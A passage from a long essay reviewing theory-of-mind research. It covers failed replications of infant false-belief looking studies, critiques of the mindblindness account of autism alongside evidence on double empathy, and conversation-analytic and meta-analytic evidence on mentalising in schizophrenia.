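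If the babies understood her mistake, they did so more than two years before children pass the test with Maxi. The result fit Leslie's theory of an early-maturing module. It also gave the critics reason to worry, because the babies seemed to be working out hidden beliefs while only watching.

Two years later Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested where two-year-olds looked when a woman seemed about to reach for a ball. Their film showed her behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. A puppet put the ball in one box, a light and a chime came on, and she reached through the window above that box. The children saw this twice, so that they would learn what to expect. In the test she turned away while the puppet took the ball out of the boxes altogether, and then turned back. After the next chime, most of the 20 children included in the analysis looked first at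 the window above the box where she should have thought the ball was.

Other laboratories then tried to repeat these results. In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues ran two versions of the watermelon experiment with 18-month-olds, changing some details on the original researchers' advice. The babies did not look longer in either version when the woman reached for the toy's real location, and they seemed to have no particular expectation about what she would do.

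Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, remade the film with the two windows. They had to exclude 28 of 48 children, nearly all because they had not looked at the correct window in the second practice round. Of the remaining 20, seven looked first at the correct window in the test. A second, more careful attempt with 78 toddlers also failed, although the same film worked with 115 adults.

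Southgate and Csibra joined the most exacting replication attempt. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed the original film to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. After excluding children who weren't attending, they had 90 left, and only 49 of these had looked at the correct window in the second practice round. In the test, 22 of the 49 looked first where the woman should have believed the ball was, no more than expected from guessing.

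The practice rounds are the bigger problem. In those, the woman had watched the puppet put the ball away, so a child needed only to understand that she wanted it. If about half the children don't look ahead even then, their looks in the test are weak evidence about false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the film could not measure what two-year-olds understand, and that their result did not support a claim either way about theory of mind in infancy.

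### The bear and the mouse

To settle such disputes, researchers formed ManyBabies, a consortium in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Its second project brought together people who had published the original findings, including Baillargeon and Southgate, and people who had failed to repeat them. They decided to start with the simpler question of whether toddlers look in different places depending on whether someone knows where an object is. Most theorists think children can make this distinction well before they understand false beliefs.

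The researchers made a new cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one arm and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows and is out of sight in the tunnel for four seconds. During that time, a child who understands the chase should look at the exit by the mouse's box. In pilot studies, about 70% of the time toddlers spent looking at either exit was spent on the correct one, so the film seemed to have solved the problem that had ruined the earlier experiments.

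In the main study, the participants first watched four ordinary chases. They then watched a test in which the mouse hid in one box, got out and moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear saw the whole move. In the ignorance condition, he saw the mouse enter the tunnel but was behind a door when it came out, and he returned only after the mouse had hidden in the second box. In both conditions, he then went into the tunnel and the picture froze.

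*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, from 47 laboratories. Another 288 toddlers took part, but the researchers could not use their data. Zimmer's Munich doctoral thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), includes the full paper.

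Adults looked much more at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was. In the researchers' statistical model, they spent about 58% of their looking time on it when he knew and 38% when he didn't. Contrary to the prediction, toddlers looked at the exit more when the bear didn't know (66%) than when he did (56%).

To judge how strong the evidence for these differences was, the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the conditions differ than if they don't. The Bayes factor for adults was above 1,000. For toddlers, it was 21 for looking time, which is strong evidence of a difference in the wrong direction, but only 2.4 for where they looked first, which is very weak evidence.

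The researchers were puzzled and tested several explanations. Older toddlers did no better than younger ones, and toddlers who had looked ahead reliably in the ordinary chases did no better than the rest. The ignorance film left a slightly longer gap after the mouse first hid, so toddlers may have forgotten where. They may also have found it too hard to follow both animals. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults switched their gaze between it and the bear about two and a half times on average, and toddlers little more than once. But toddlers who switched more often were no better at anticipating the bear.

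The adults' result is also a little odd. In the ignorance condition, they leaned towards the wrong exit, although the bear had not seen the mouse go into either box and so had no more reason to try one exit than the other. Perhaps they followed a rule that people who don't know get things wrong, which is close to the reasoning Fabricius attributes to five-year-olds. The researchers had allowed for such a rule in their predictions. They have not yet used the film to test false beliefs.

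A journal had accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected the data, so that a disappointing result would not be a reason to reject the paper. In June 2025 the finished paper was under review at *Child Development*. In February 2026 Lancaster University's repository still listed it as an unrefereed preprint, and no journal seems to have published it yet.

### Whom the failures hurt

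The failures weaken the argument from the looking experiments that babies have a working concept of belief. They don't affect theory-theorists like Wellman, who think that children acquire the concept at around four. Rakoczy, one of the leaders of ManyBabies 2, still defends that view with Schidelko in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026).

The adults did well even though they, like the toddlers, could only watch, with no way to warn the bear or join the chase. Critics who blame the toddlers' failure on being spectators would therefore have to add that people learn to follow a scene from outside after years of dealing with others. Carpendale and Lewis hold a similar view, but nobody used it to predict that toddlers would look the wrong way. If the toddlers had passed, the critics would probably have said that looking at a cartoon has little to do with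 understanding people. So if they treated the failure as strong evidence for their side, they would be protecting their own view in the way Reddy and Morris complain about.

The method may be at fault. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review ten years of ManyBabies and list ManyBabies 2 among several projects whose results were null or the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They point out that larger samples make it easier to detect an effect in a group but do not show whether a baby who looks longer is surprised, interested or confused. Looking is still informative, though. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled many looking experiments and found that babies respond to what is new in meaning as well as to what merely looks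 new. In another study in Zimmer's thesis, toddlers' looks at 27 months already distinguished between a speaker who said "know" and one who said "think".

Some studies that measure something other than where babies look have more encouraging results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed 15-month-olds two characters who each opened a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. The toddlers' preferences between the characters seemed to depend on what each believed was in the box, as well as on what was really there. The experiment relies on the assumption that toddlers favour helpful characters, but another ManyBabies project, in 37 laboratories, failed to confirm that babies do.

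The critics' best evidence comes from experiments in which the baby can take part. Powell and colleagues repeated one by David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello. A woman puts a toy tiger in a box and leaves the room. While she is away, her colleague moves it to another box and locks both. The woman returns, tugs at the first box and looks confused. Of 94 toddlers about 18 months old, 59 went to the box holding the tiger instead of the one she was pulling. In the original experiment, toddlers who knew that she had seen the move tended to help her open the empty box.

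This need not mean that the toddlers attributed a false belief to her. A toddler who realises only that the woman doesn't know where the tiger is could guess that she is looking for it. Powell and colleagues did not repeat the condition in which she had seen the move, and in another laboratory toddlers in that condition still went to the toy slightly more than half the time. More generally, Louisa Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 attempted replications in 2018 and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes whatever the method.

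Still, Powell and colleagues fully replicated one experiment, in which Birgit Knudsen and Ulf Liszkowski had found that toddlers will point to correct an adult who is about to make a mistake. Their pointing fits the practical understanding of beliefs that Moll and colleagues attribute to toddlers. At two, Ella might not have known where to look when the bear went into the tunnel, but if her father had gone to the wrong cupboard for the biscuits, she could have pointed to the right one.

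## Autism: a missing theory or a different way of taking part

By the time children start school, they will probably know that Maxi will look for his chocolate where he left it, even though it was moved while he was away. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) put the same kind of question to 20 autistic children with an average age of nearly twelve, and 16 of them got it wrong.

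Autism is a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties with social communication, along with features such as repetitive behaviour, intense interests and unusual reactions to noise or touch. Baron-Cohen and colleagues thought a missing theory of mind might explain the social difficulties. They tested autistic children with the story of Sally, Anne and the marble. They also tested 27 typical children, who were about four and a half on average, and 14 children with Down's syndrome, who were included to check whether a general learning disability would explain failure. Twenty-three of the typical children passed, as did 12 of the children with Down's syndrome.

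Each child saw the story twice, and the second time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket. Every child could say where it had started and where it was now. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location both times, so they were not guessing.

The researchers concluded that most autistic children cannot represent what other people believe. In Leslie's model, the mechanism for representing beliefs also lets a toddler pretend that a banana is a telephone. Autistic children seldom play such games, so a fault in this mechanism could account for both problems. The four autistic children who passed did not stand out on any other measure, and the researchers recommended studying them further.

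In this small study, the success of the children with Down's syndrome is almost as surprising as the failure of the autistic children. The children with Down's syndrome scored, on average, like typical children just under three on a vocabulary test, and an equation that Wellman and colleagues later fitted predicts that typical children of that age answer false-belief questions correctly about three times in ten. The children with Down's syndrome had lived much longer, which may have helped them, but other researchers have since found that children with the syndrome often fail. The autistic children's vocabularies matched those of typical children of nearly five and a half, so a small vocabulary doesn't explain why they did so badly.

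The outdated photograph test, which three-year-olds also find hard, was a better control. Debbie Zaitchik introduced it in 1990, and as The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts, Baron-Cohen and Leslie were quick to use it. Autistic children who failed the Sally test generally did well with the photograph, which suggested a problem specific to minds. But an old photograph correctly shows how things were, so it isn't wrong. In 2005 Dermot Bowler and colleagues used a driverless train that followed a misleading signal, and autistic children had trouble with that too.

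Baron-Cohen called the supposed lack of a theory of mind in autism "mindblindness". According to Gross's *A theory of mind*, this was the most influential theory of autism in the 1980s and 1990s. Gopnik imagined a gathering as a mindblind person would see it, with noisy bags of skin draped over chairs and moving for no reason she could understand. This is much like Descartes's view of hats and coats. Supporters of the mindblindness theory agree with the critics that most people don't see others this way, but they think autistic people do.

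### People who do need a theory

Emma Williams checked this description against autobiographical writings by ten people diagnosed with high-functioning autism or Asperger's syndrome. Doctors then used the Asperger's label for autistic people without marked delays in language or general ability. The writers knew that other people had minds, and they tried to understand other people by observing them and working out rules.

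Autistic authors often describe working out other people's behaviour by reasoning about it. Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she kept a mental library of scenes showing how people behaved, which she replayed to work out what people would do in similar circumstances. Gunilla Gerland, a Swedish writer, concluded that people perhaps enjoy being drawn into conflicts, and that "they can say something is upsetting when in fact they like it".

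This method resembles the theorising that Gopnik attributes to children, but Williams found that it led to inflexibility and frequent social breakdown. Suppose Sam, who is autistic, has learned that colleagues who say "We must have lunch sometime" don't mean it. The rule works until a new colleague does mean it and takes offence when Sam doesn't follow up. Sam can add an exception for new colleagues, but will then need another rule for when the exception applies, and so on, which is Ryle's regress. Most of Sam's colleagues never learned the rule. They can tell whether someone means it from how she says it and whether she reaches for her diary.

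On Williams's reading, people who rely on a theory of mind struggle with others, while other people rarely need one because they have been learning to engage with others since infancy. Theory-theorists had said the opposite, that people get on with each other because they have a theory and that autistic people struggle because they lack one.

But defenders of theory of mind had an explanation for such people before Williams wrote about them. Frith and Happé argued in 1999 that people with high-functioning autism often acquire an explicit theory of mind late and with effort. On this view, other people have a fast, unconscious theory, and Grandin's library is a slow substitute for it. Williams's argument also requires that fluent understanding involve no theory at all, and autobiographies can't show that, because nobody can report using an unconscious theory.

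Ten authors are also a small and unusual sample. They write well, reflect on themselves and have usually set out to explain autism to readers who aren't autistic. Many autistic people speak little or not at all, and they may not deal with others by rules. Non-autistic people might also describe rules if they had to write a book about how they handle social situations. The autobiographies are good evidence against the claim that all autistic people are blind to minds, since a few counterexamples are enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about how autistic people in general understand others, and weaker still about everyone else.

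The psychiatrist Peter Hobson had proposed since the 1980s that the trouble in autism begins with relating to people emotionally. In his view, a baby responds to a smile as a smile, without having to infer a feeling from a body, and learns what people are from such exchanges. He thought a child for whom these exchanges go differently will later find it hard to think about beliefs. As support, he pointed to children born blind, some of whom behave in ways that resemble autism. They can't see a parent's face turn from them to a toy and light up, so they miss much of what other babies learn about people's attitudes to things. Blind children also tend to pass false-belief tests late.

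Shanker and Stieben (2009), in *The Roots of Mindblindness*, a chapter in Leudar and Costall's book, likewise look to early emotional exchange. Shanker had worked with the child psychiatrist Stanley Greenspan, who thought that some babies are born with difficulties that disrupt the back-and-forth of looks, sounds and gestures with their parents. A baby who finds a voice too loud may turn away, and her father, getting no smile, may try less or try too hard. On this account, failing the test with Sally would be a late consequence of many such disappointments and would not require a broken theory of mind mechanism. Colombino, who shared the other critics' interest in everyday dealings, looked at autistic children in classrooms, where a teacher who gets an unexpected answer can ask the question another way.

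Hobson and Shanker propose how the trouble could develop, which the mindblindness account does not, but they still locate its origin in the autistic child. Williams does too, arguing that autistic people use rules because they find fluent engagement hard. Autistic researchers later objected to this part of the critics' position as well.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

For years Baron-Cohen maintained that mindblindness affected everyone on the autistic spectrum, and he and his colleagues described it as specific to autism. An earlier draft of *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (LaCroix, 2023) lists how many autistic participants failed theory-of-mind tests. The proportion was 85% in one study, 45% in another and only 10% in a third. *Meta-Analyses Comparing Theory of Mind Abilities of Individuals with Autism* (Yirmiya, Erel and colleagues, 1998) concluded that people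 with intellectual disabilities were also impaired, so failure is not confined to autism.

The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the autistic rhetoric scholar Yergeau collected the evidence against the theory in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They report that a child's vocabulary is a better predictor of success on false-belief tests than whether the child is autistic, and that several teams have found no significant difference between autistic and other children on the kind of test used in 1985.

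Their most striking example is a 1986 experiment in which Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked children to put pictures in order. In one set, a boy takes a girl's teddy bear while she is smelling a flower, and she turns round to find it gone. Autistic children did much worse than typical children on stories like this, by 1.7 standard deviations. When four other teams repeated the experiment, their pooled difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The original results should have been a warning, because the typical children did badly on pictures of a boy kicking a rock down a hill, which the researchers had considered the easiest kind.

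Researchers have also devised harder tests for adults. In Strange Stories, people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, and in Reading the Mind in the Eyes they choose a word for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. If both tests measured theory of mind, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found an average correlation of 0.09 across 27 samples, so a person's score on one test barely predicts their score on the other.

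The case has weaknesses. A critic's series of blog posts, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, objects that researchers usually claim a partial deficit, not a total lack, and that some of the studies comparing tests had no autistic participants. The second objection doesn't defeat the case, because tests whose results disagree among non-autistic people are doubtful measures of a single ability in anyone.

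Gernsbacher and Yergeau pooled more than a dozen replications of the Strange Stories test and found that autistic people scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on average, a much smaller gap than the 1.7 in the original study. They describe this result as overlapping zero, but they used a 99.9% confidence interval, which is unusually wide. The ordinary 95% interval, calculated from their figures, runs from about 0.08 to 0.38 and excludes zero, so the replications support a small average difference. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list many studies in which theory-of-mind scores did not significantly predict social behaviour, but a small study can easily miss a weak link. When other researchers pooled studies of children, they found a weak link between theory-of-mind scores and popularity.

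LaCroix (2026) rejects both the strong claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind and the weak claim that they often have difficulty with it. He calls the research a degenerating programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research whose followers keep adjusting it to fit awkward results and stop predicting anything new. For example, when autistic adults passed the test with Sally, researchers said it was too easy and made a harder one. Reddy and Morris made a similar complaint about the word "precursor".

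LaCroix's charge of pseudoscience fits the claim that every autistic person would prove mindblind on a subtle enough test, because no result could refute that claim. It fits the weak claim badly, because a difference in averages could turn out to be zero, as it nearly did in the picture-story replications. LaCroix also argues that the tests are too flawed to support even the weak claim, which is a better objection.

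*Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?* (Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico, 2026) attributes the paradigm's persistence partly to the benefits of standardised tests. Many researchers already have the Sally-Anne test, know how to score it and can compare their results with those of other researchers.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

Sam's colleagues might also have trouble understanding Sam. If Sam says "No, I don't like lunch with people I don't know", they may take it as an insult when Sam meant to give information. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, called this the double empathy problem. His later definition, quoted in *The social self*, describes a breakdown in mutual understanding that can happen between any two people and is more likely when their dispositions are very different. Autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, but psychologists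 had studied only how autistic people misunderstand others.

Jim Sinclair, another autistic writer, had made a similar point twenty years earlier. Other people's perspectives were as foreign to Sinclair as Sinclair's was to them, but Sinclair knew this and made an effort to understand them, while they assumed they already understood.

A further, practical complaint is that if autistic people don't understand minds, including their own, doctors and teachers have a reason to disregard what they say about themselves, even when they say the theory is wrong. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote autistic authors who say the theory has harmed them in this way. The claim that autistic people don't understand their own minds also has little support. *Beyond Theory of Mind* describes a study of 30 autistic and 26 other adolescents in which the autistic group did worse at interpreting animated shapes but just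 as well at judging what they themselves knew.

If Milton is right, autistic people should understand each other better than non-autistic people understand them. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested something close to this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), with 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three had no autistic members, and three alternated autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told the first person a story about a bear's surreal adventure, containing 30 details. That person told it to the second, and so on. On average, people in the autistic chains passed on 13.0 details, people in the non-autistic chains 12.4, and people in the mixed chains 8.9. People in the mixed chains also tended to report less rapport with the person who had told them the story.

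The result attracted a lot of attention, but it rested on three chains of each kind. Nobody can pass on a detail they never heard, so one poor retelling near the start lowers every later score. The first people in the mixed chains passed on about five and a half fewer details than the first people in the non-autistic chains, although both groups were non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher. Crompton and colleagues write that the mixed chains then lost details faster, but the figures in their regression imply that the gap narrowed. They suggest that the first tellers in the mixed chains may have been anxious or may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, which would be a misunderstanding of the kind Milton describes. The difference could also be chance, since there were only three such tellers.

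Their larger study in 2025 had 311 participants. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups passed on the story equally well. The university presents this as confirming the earlier findings, and it does confirm that autistic people can pass information to each other as well as anyone else can. But the loss of information in mixed chains, which was the best evidence for double empathy in 2020, did not appear again.

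The team also tried a task that depended less on words. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), 310 adults showed each other how to twist a 24-piece puzzle into the shape of a dog. The team expected the mixed chains to do worse, but again they didn't. The two studies had much the same team and almost the same number of participants, so many of the same people may have taken part in both.

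The difference in how people felt did survive. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that mixed pairs had less rapport, and that rapport was better when people knew whether their partner was autistic. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes a possible reason. Non-autistic pairs feel more rapport when they look at each other and make small noises of agreement, but autistic pairs feel more when they do less of this. So a non-autistic person might take Sam's silence for boredom, and Sam might find the nodding distracting. Critics of theory of mind should welcome this result because it concerns how people respond to each other while they talk, whereas retelling a story about a bear doesn't require anyone to consider what the teller thinks.

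Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing whether people understand each other's thoughts and feelings, though with viewers who can't reply. In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, Yonat Rum, Baron-Cohen and others filmed ten adults, five of them autistic, telling true stories about their lives. The storytellers rated what they had felt, and 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic viewers rated what they thought the storytellers were feeling. The two groups were about equally accurate, although non-autistic viewers said they felt more empathy. Autistic viewers were very slightly better than the others at reading autistic storytellers, but the difference was not statistically significant. *When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026) reports that autistic viewers often described thinking hard about their answers, much like the authors Williams read.

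In *Mutual (Mis)Understanding*, a study published in June 2026, 106 adults watched films of an autistic and a non-autistic person talking and inferred what each had been thinking. The 55 autistic viewers were less accurate overall and no better at reading the autistic speakers. Both groups found the autistic speakers harder to read. Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, reports that autistic and non-autistic people learned about others' likes and dislikes in very similar ways, but that autistic people's preferences varied more and were harder to predict.

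These results support half of Milton's idea. Non-autistic people misread autistic people, and tests that score only autistic people miss this. But the evidence that autistic people are better at reading one another is weak. *The double empathy problem* (2024) warns that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confused it with others. Autistic people often say they find each other easier to talk to, but this may have more to do with comfort than accuracy.

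### What a defender can still claim

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, who wrote the 1985 paper, still defend theory of mind as a way of understanding autism. With thirteen colleagues, they replied to LaCroix in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, which argues that he ignores a large number of meta-analyses and concludes that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability" in theory of mind. This is a much weaker claim than saying that autistic people as a whole are mindblind, but the evidence can support it. Tager-Flusberg, one of the thirteen, had already moved in this direction. Her *Evaluating the Theory-of-Mind Hypothesis of Autism* (2007) argued that autism also involves difficulties with social and emotional information that go beyond theory of mind.

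Defenders can also argue that the usual tests miss the real difficulty. In *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, autistic adults explained the Strange Stories as well and as quickly as other adults, but their eye movements suggested some difficulty in following a character's false belief when nobody asked about it. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* reports that 22 autistic children did worse on a looking test than typical children and small groups of children with two genetic syndromes. These findings are what Frith and Happé would predict, and they also fit Williams's picture of people who work out deliberately what others see at once. But looking tests have a poor record with toddlers, so these results offer only limited support.

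Double empathy does not refute theory of mind either. If people understand others by simulating them, autistic and non-autistic people should each do worse at understanding the other, because their minds differ. The same holds if people rely on a theory they have learned mostly from one kind of person. CRAE's *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism* summarises a 2025 paper by Emily Long, Caroline Catmur and Geoffrey Bird, who reject talk of "lacking" theory of mind and propose a framework called Mind-space. They suggest that people represent how minds differ from one another and use this to judge what a particular person is likely to think. Sam's colleagues have met few people like Sam, so they misjudge what Sam's mind is like. This account can accommodate Milton's observation without giving up mentalising.

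The critics need to explain why autistic children do worse on average at predicting where Sally will look. Carpendale and Lewis's account suggests that deaf children whose parents don't sign pass the test late because they have had less conversation, and the critics could explain autistic children's results in a similar way. An autistic child may hear as many words as her sister but have fewer conversations that go well, which would also explain why a good vocabulary wasn't enough in 1985. If so, autistic children who spend more time with people they find easy to talk to, some of them autistic, should pass earlier than other autistic children with the same vocabulary. If a specific mechanism is impaired instead, that extra time should help much less.

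## Patients with schizophrenia talking to their doctors

The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler coined the word "autism" to describe how some of his patients with schizophrenia withdrew from other people into themselves. In 1991 Uta Frith, a co-author of the 1985 study of autistic children, and Christopher Frith suggested that a similar cognitive fault might lie behind both autism and schizophrenia. Christopher Frith developed the suggestion into a theory of schizophrenia the following year. According to a 2026 review, *Schizophrenia endophenotypes*, researchers still mostly discuss theory of mind in schizophrenia with reference to his work.

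About one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia, usually as an adult. Psychiatrists divide its symptoms into positive ones, such as hearing voices or having delusions, and negative ones, such as speaking little and losing interest in other people. Some patients also have thought disorder, which makes their talk hard to follow.

### What Frith predicted

Frith hypothesises that many symptoms of schizophrenia arise because patients misjudge what other people think and intend. Suppose Daniel, who has schizophrenia, passes two strangers laughing at a bus stop and is certain that they are laughing at him. He still explains people's behaviour by their intentions, so he hasn't lost his theory of mind, but he is wrong about what these two intend. Frith (2004), in *Schizophrenia and theory of mind*, therefore calls it misleading to speak of a theory-of-mind deficit in schizophrenia. Many patients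 also had no obvious trouble with other people until they fell ill. He thinks the fault lies in their mentalising. Patients with mainly negative symptoms may do too little of it, and patients with paranoid delusions may do too much. Most tests can't distinguish these problems, because both lead to wrong answers.

Frith also expected patients with schizophrenia to have trouble in conversation. Speakers have to judge what their listeners already know in order to follow Grice's maxim of saying as much as is needed and no more. Some patients break the maxim by talking at normal length but conveying very little. Others suddenly say things that seem unrelated to what came before. Frith thinks these patients may be assuming knowledge that the listener doesn't have.

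In 1996 Rhiannon Corcoran and Frith tested patients' grasp of such maxims with short stories. In one, Jo is in a tobacconist's and the assistant asks what he would like. The patient chooses whether Jo is more likely to say "A packet of cigarettes please" or "Twenty Benson and Hedges please". The first answer isn't informative enough, because the assistant would have to ask which brand. Patients with schizophrenia did worse than healthy people and other psychiatric patients, but only because those with negative symptoms did badly. Patients with mainly paranoid symptoms scored in the normal range, although a study in 2002 found that they too had trouble noticing irrelevant replies. In these tests the patients judged what somebody else should say, rather than taking part in a conversation themselves.

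### Eighty hours of recordings

Rosemarie McCabe, Leudar and Antaki looked for these failures in patients' own conversations. In 2004 they reported on more than 80 hours of recordings, covering 32 outpatient consultations and three courses of cognitive behaviour therapy, a talking treatment in which patient and therapist examine the patient's beliefs together. The patients had chronic schizophrenia, and many still had delusions and other symptoms. The researchers used conversation analysis to see where patients took account of what the other person knew, thought or wanted, and where they failed to.

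One patient contrasted what his parents "know" with what his sister "thinks". Unlike "thinks", "know" commits the speaker to the claim, so the patient was showing his own position on his relatives' views as well as reporting them. Someone who couldn't distinguish other people's beliefs from the facts would have no reason to draw this contrast.

A clinician asked another patient, "What do you think I think?" This question is harder than the one about where Maxi will look for his chocolate, because the answer is a belief about a belief. Psychologists call these second-order beliefs, and children usually learn to answer test questions about them some years after they pass the false-belief test. McCabe and her colleagues found that patients appropriately reported other people's second-order mental states as well as simpler ones.

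A third patient asked why people do not believe that he is God, which he could ask only if he had noticed that they don't.

According to McCabe and her colleagues, patients had trouble when they tried to justify their delusions. They knew that others did not share them and tried to reconcile others' views with their own, but they couldn't make their reasons understandable to the person they were talking to. They kept their beliefs even though they could tell that they hadn't convinced anyone.

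Frith called these results very clear and accepted that the patients had mentalised accurately. He thought their one failure still fitted his theory, because changing someone's mind takes deliberate thought about what that person believes, and he had come to suspect that patients have trouble specifically with deliberate mentalising. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a man who believes he is God has no good reasons to offer, so he will fail to persuade his psychiatrist however well he understands her.

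### What the recordings can't show

In *Do patients with schizophrenia attribute mental states in a referential communication task?* (2009), Champagne-Lavau, Fossard and colleagues criticised McCabe and her colleagues for having no healthy comparison group and not giving the patients a standard test. They also objected that McCabe's team had not explained how they chose their extracts or what counted as success, which made the analysis seem to rest on intuition.

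Conversation analysts would answer that they print the extracts so that readers can check the interpretation, and that one clear case is enough to show that a patient can do something. This is a good answer if Frith's claim is that patients can't take account of other people's beliefs, but not if it is only that they do so less often or less well than other people. To test the weaker claim, someone would have to count the misunderstandings and compare them with those of healthy people talking to the same doctors. Conversation analysts seldom count, and they had seldom worked in psychiatry, as *Establishing mutual understanding in interaction* (2009) points out.

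The patients were also well enough to live at home and keep appointments, so the recordings are little evidence about people in an acute episode, when test scores tend to be worst.

The consultations may also have been easy because patients with delusions have usually heard many times, from relatives and doctors, that nobody believes them. The man who thinks he is God did not have to infer anyone's disbelief from subtle signs. The critics will say that people mostly do make their beliefs plain, but Frith's theory is about cases like the strangers at the bus stop, who haven't told Daniel why they are laughing. If he misreads strangers but understands his psychiatrist, recordings of his consultations won't show the problem.

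### Keeping the vocabulary

McCabe, Leudar and Antaki concluded that the patients had "intact ToM [theory of mind] skills". This is an odd conclusion for Leudar and Antaki, because in the same year Leudar and Costall asked where the theory in theory of mind was, and Antaki argued that people don't get along by reading each other's minds. If patients show these skills when they talk to their doctors, then presumably everyone else does too.

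The paper makes more sense as an argument on its opponents' terms. Frith's followers say that patients lack certain skills, so the researchers look for those skills, as Frith's followers define them, and find them. This can refute Frith without accepting his vocabulary, but it can't support the strong claim that nobody needs a theory of mind. The paper leaves open whether it should be read this way.

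The man who asks why people don't believe he is God may well be complaining and asking his doctor to take a side. Antaki might say that he is doing these things and not reporting a mental state. One could try to describe all the extracts this way, without mental-state vocabulary. But the man's complaint depends on people really not believing him, just as the radio host's excuse depended on his really having thought the subject was Vietnam.

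McCabe's later work does not settle the question. In her paper for the 2004 special issue of *Theory & Psychology*, she argued that theory of mind does not adequately explain schizophrenia. A person could agree with that and still think that patients, like everyone else, have a theory of mind. In *Specifying Interactional Markers of Schizophrenia in Clinical Consultations*, a chapter in *Against Theory of Mind*, McCabe (2009) wrote that patients generally "adequately represent their own and others' mental states" and use this competence to communicate. Coulter, who rejects talk of inner representations, would have had reason to object to this chapter.

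McCabe does change the question. Patients see that others disagree with them and notice the discomfort this causes on both sides, yet they don't give way. She asks whether they are equally stubborn about other things or only about delusions and other symptoms, and why they hold out against other people's accounts of their problems. These are better questions than whether patients know what their doctors think, and we can't answer them by saying that patients fail to infer mental states.

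### What the tests find

People with schizophrenia do much worse than healthy people on theory of mind tests. *Correlations of Theory of Mind Deficits with Clinical Patterns* summarises an early meta-analysis by Sprong and colleagues, which found gaps of 1.19 standard deviations for questions about a false belief, 1.44 for questions about a belief about a belief, 1.04 for understanding indirect remarks and 0.96 for working out intentions. On the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, *Assessing social cognition in patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls* reports an average score of 19.8 out of 36 for 1,836 patients and 25.5 for 23,675 healthy people. People with more schooling did better in both groups.

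*Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions* (Tsui, Lo and Chan, 2025), a recent and larger comparison, found much the same. It pooled 89 studies that used picture tests, such as comic strips that people have to finish or put in order. Patients with schizophrenia scored 0.96 standard deviations below healthy people, and those in the early stages of the illness scored 0.79 below. Autistic people scored 0.51 below, a significantly smaller gap than for schizophrenia.

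Tsui and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which may have inflated these figures. They also found that the tests were too easy for healthy people, who averaged between 85% and 89% of the maximum on the four tests most prone to this problem. The clinical groups, with all diagnoses combined, averaged between 71% and 81%. The average gap of 0.96 standard deviations is large by the usual conventions, but if scores followed a bell curve, about one patient in six would still do better than the typical healthy person. These results indicate that the patients had at least some idea what others think.

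The scores are also related to how patients live. In 2011 Anne-Kathrin Fett and colleagues reported in *The relationship between neurocognition and social cognition with functional outcomes in schizophrenia* that theory of mind was more closely linked to patients' functioning than any other ability they examined. Its correlation with community functioning, which covers daily activities and relationships, was 0.48. Defenders of theory of mind can fairly argue that the tests must measure something real to produce such a result.

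Later estimates are lower. Halverson, Orleans-Pobee and colleagues (2019), in *Pathways to functional outcomes in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, pooled 166 studies of 12,868 people. Social cognition, which includes theory of mind and recognising emotions, explained 7.3% of the variation in functioning beyond what memory, attention and similar abilities explained. Those abilities explained a further 4.4% that social cognition did not. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

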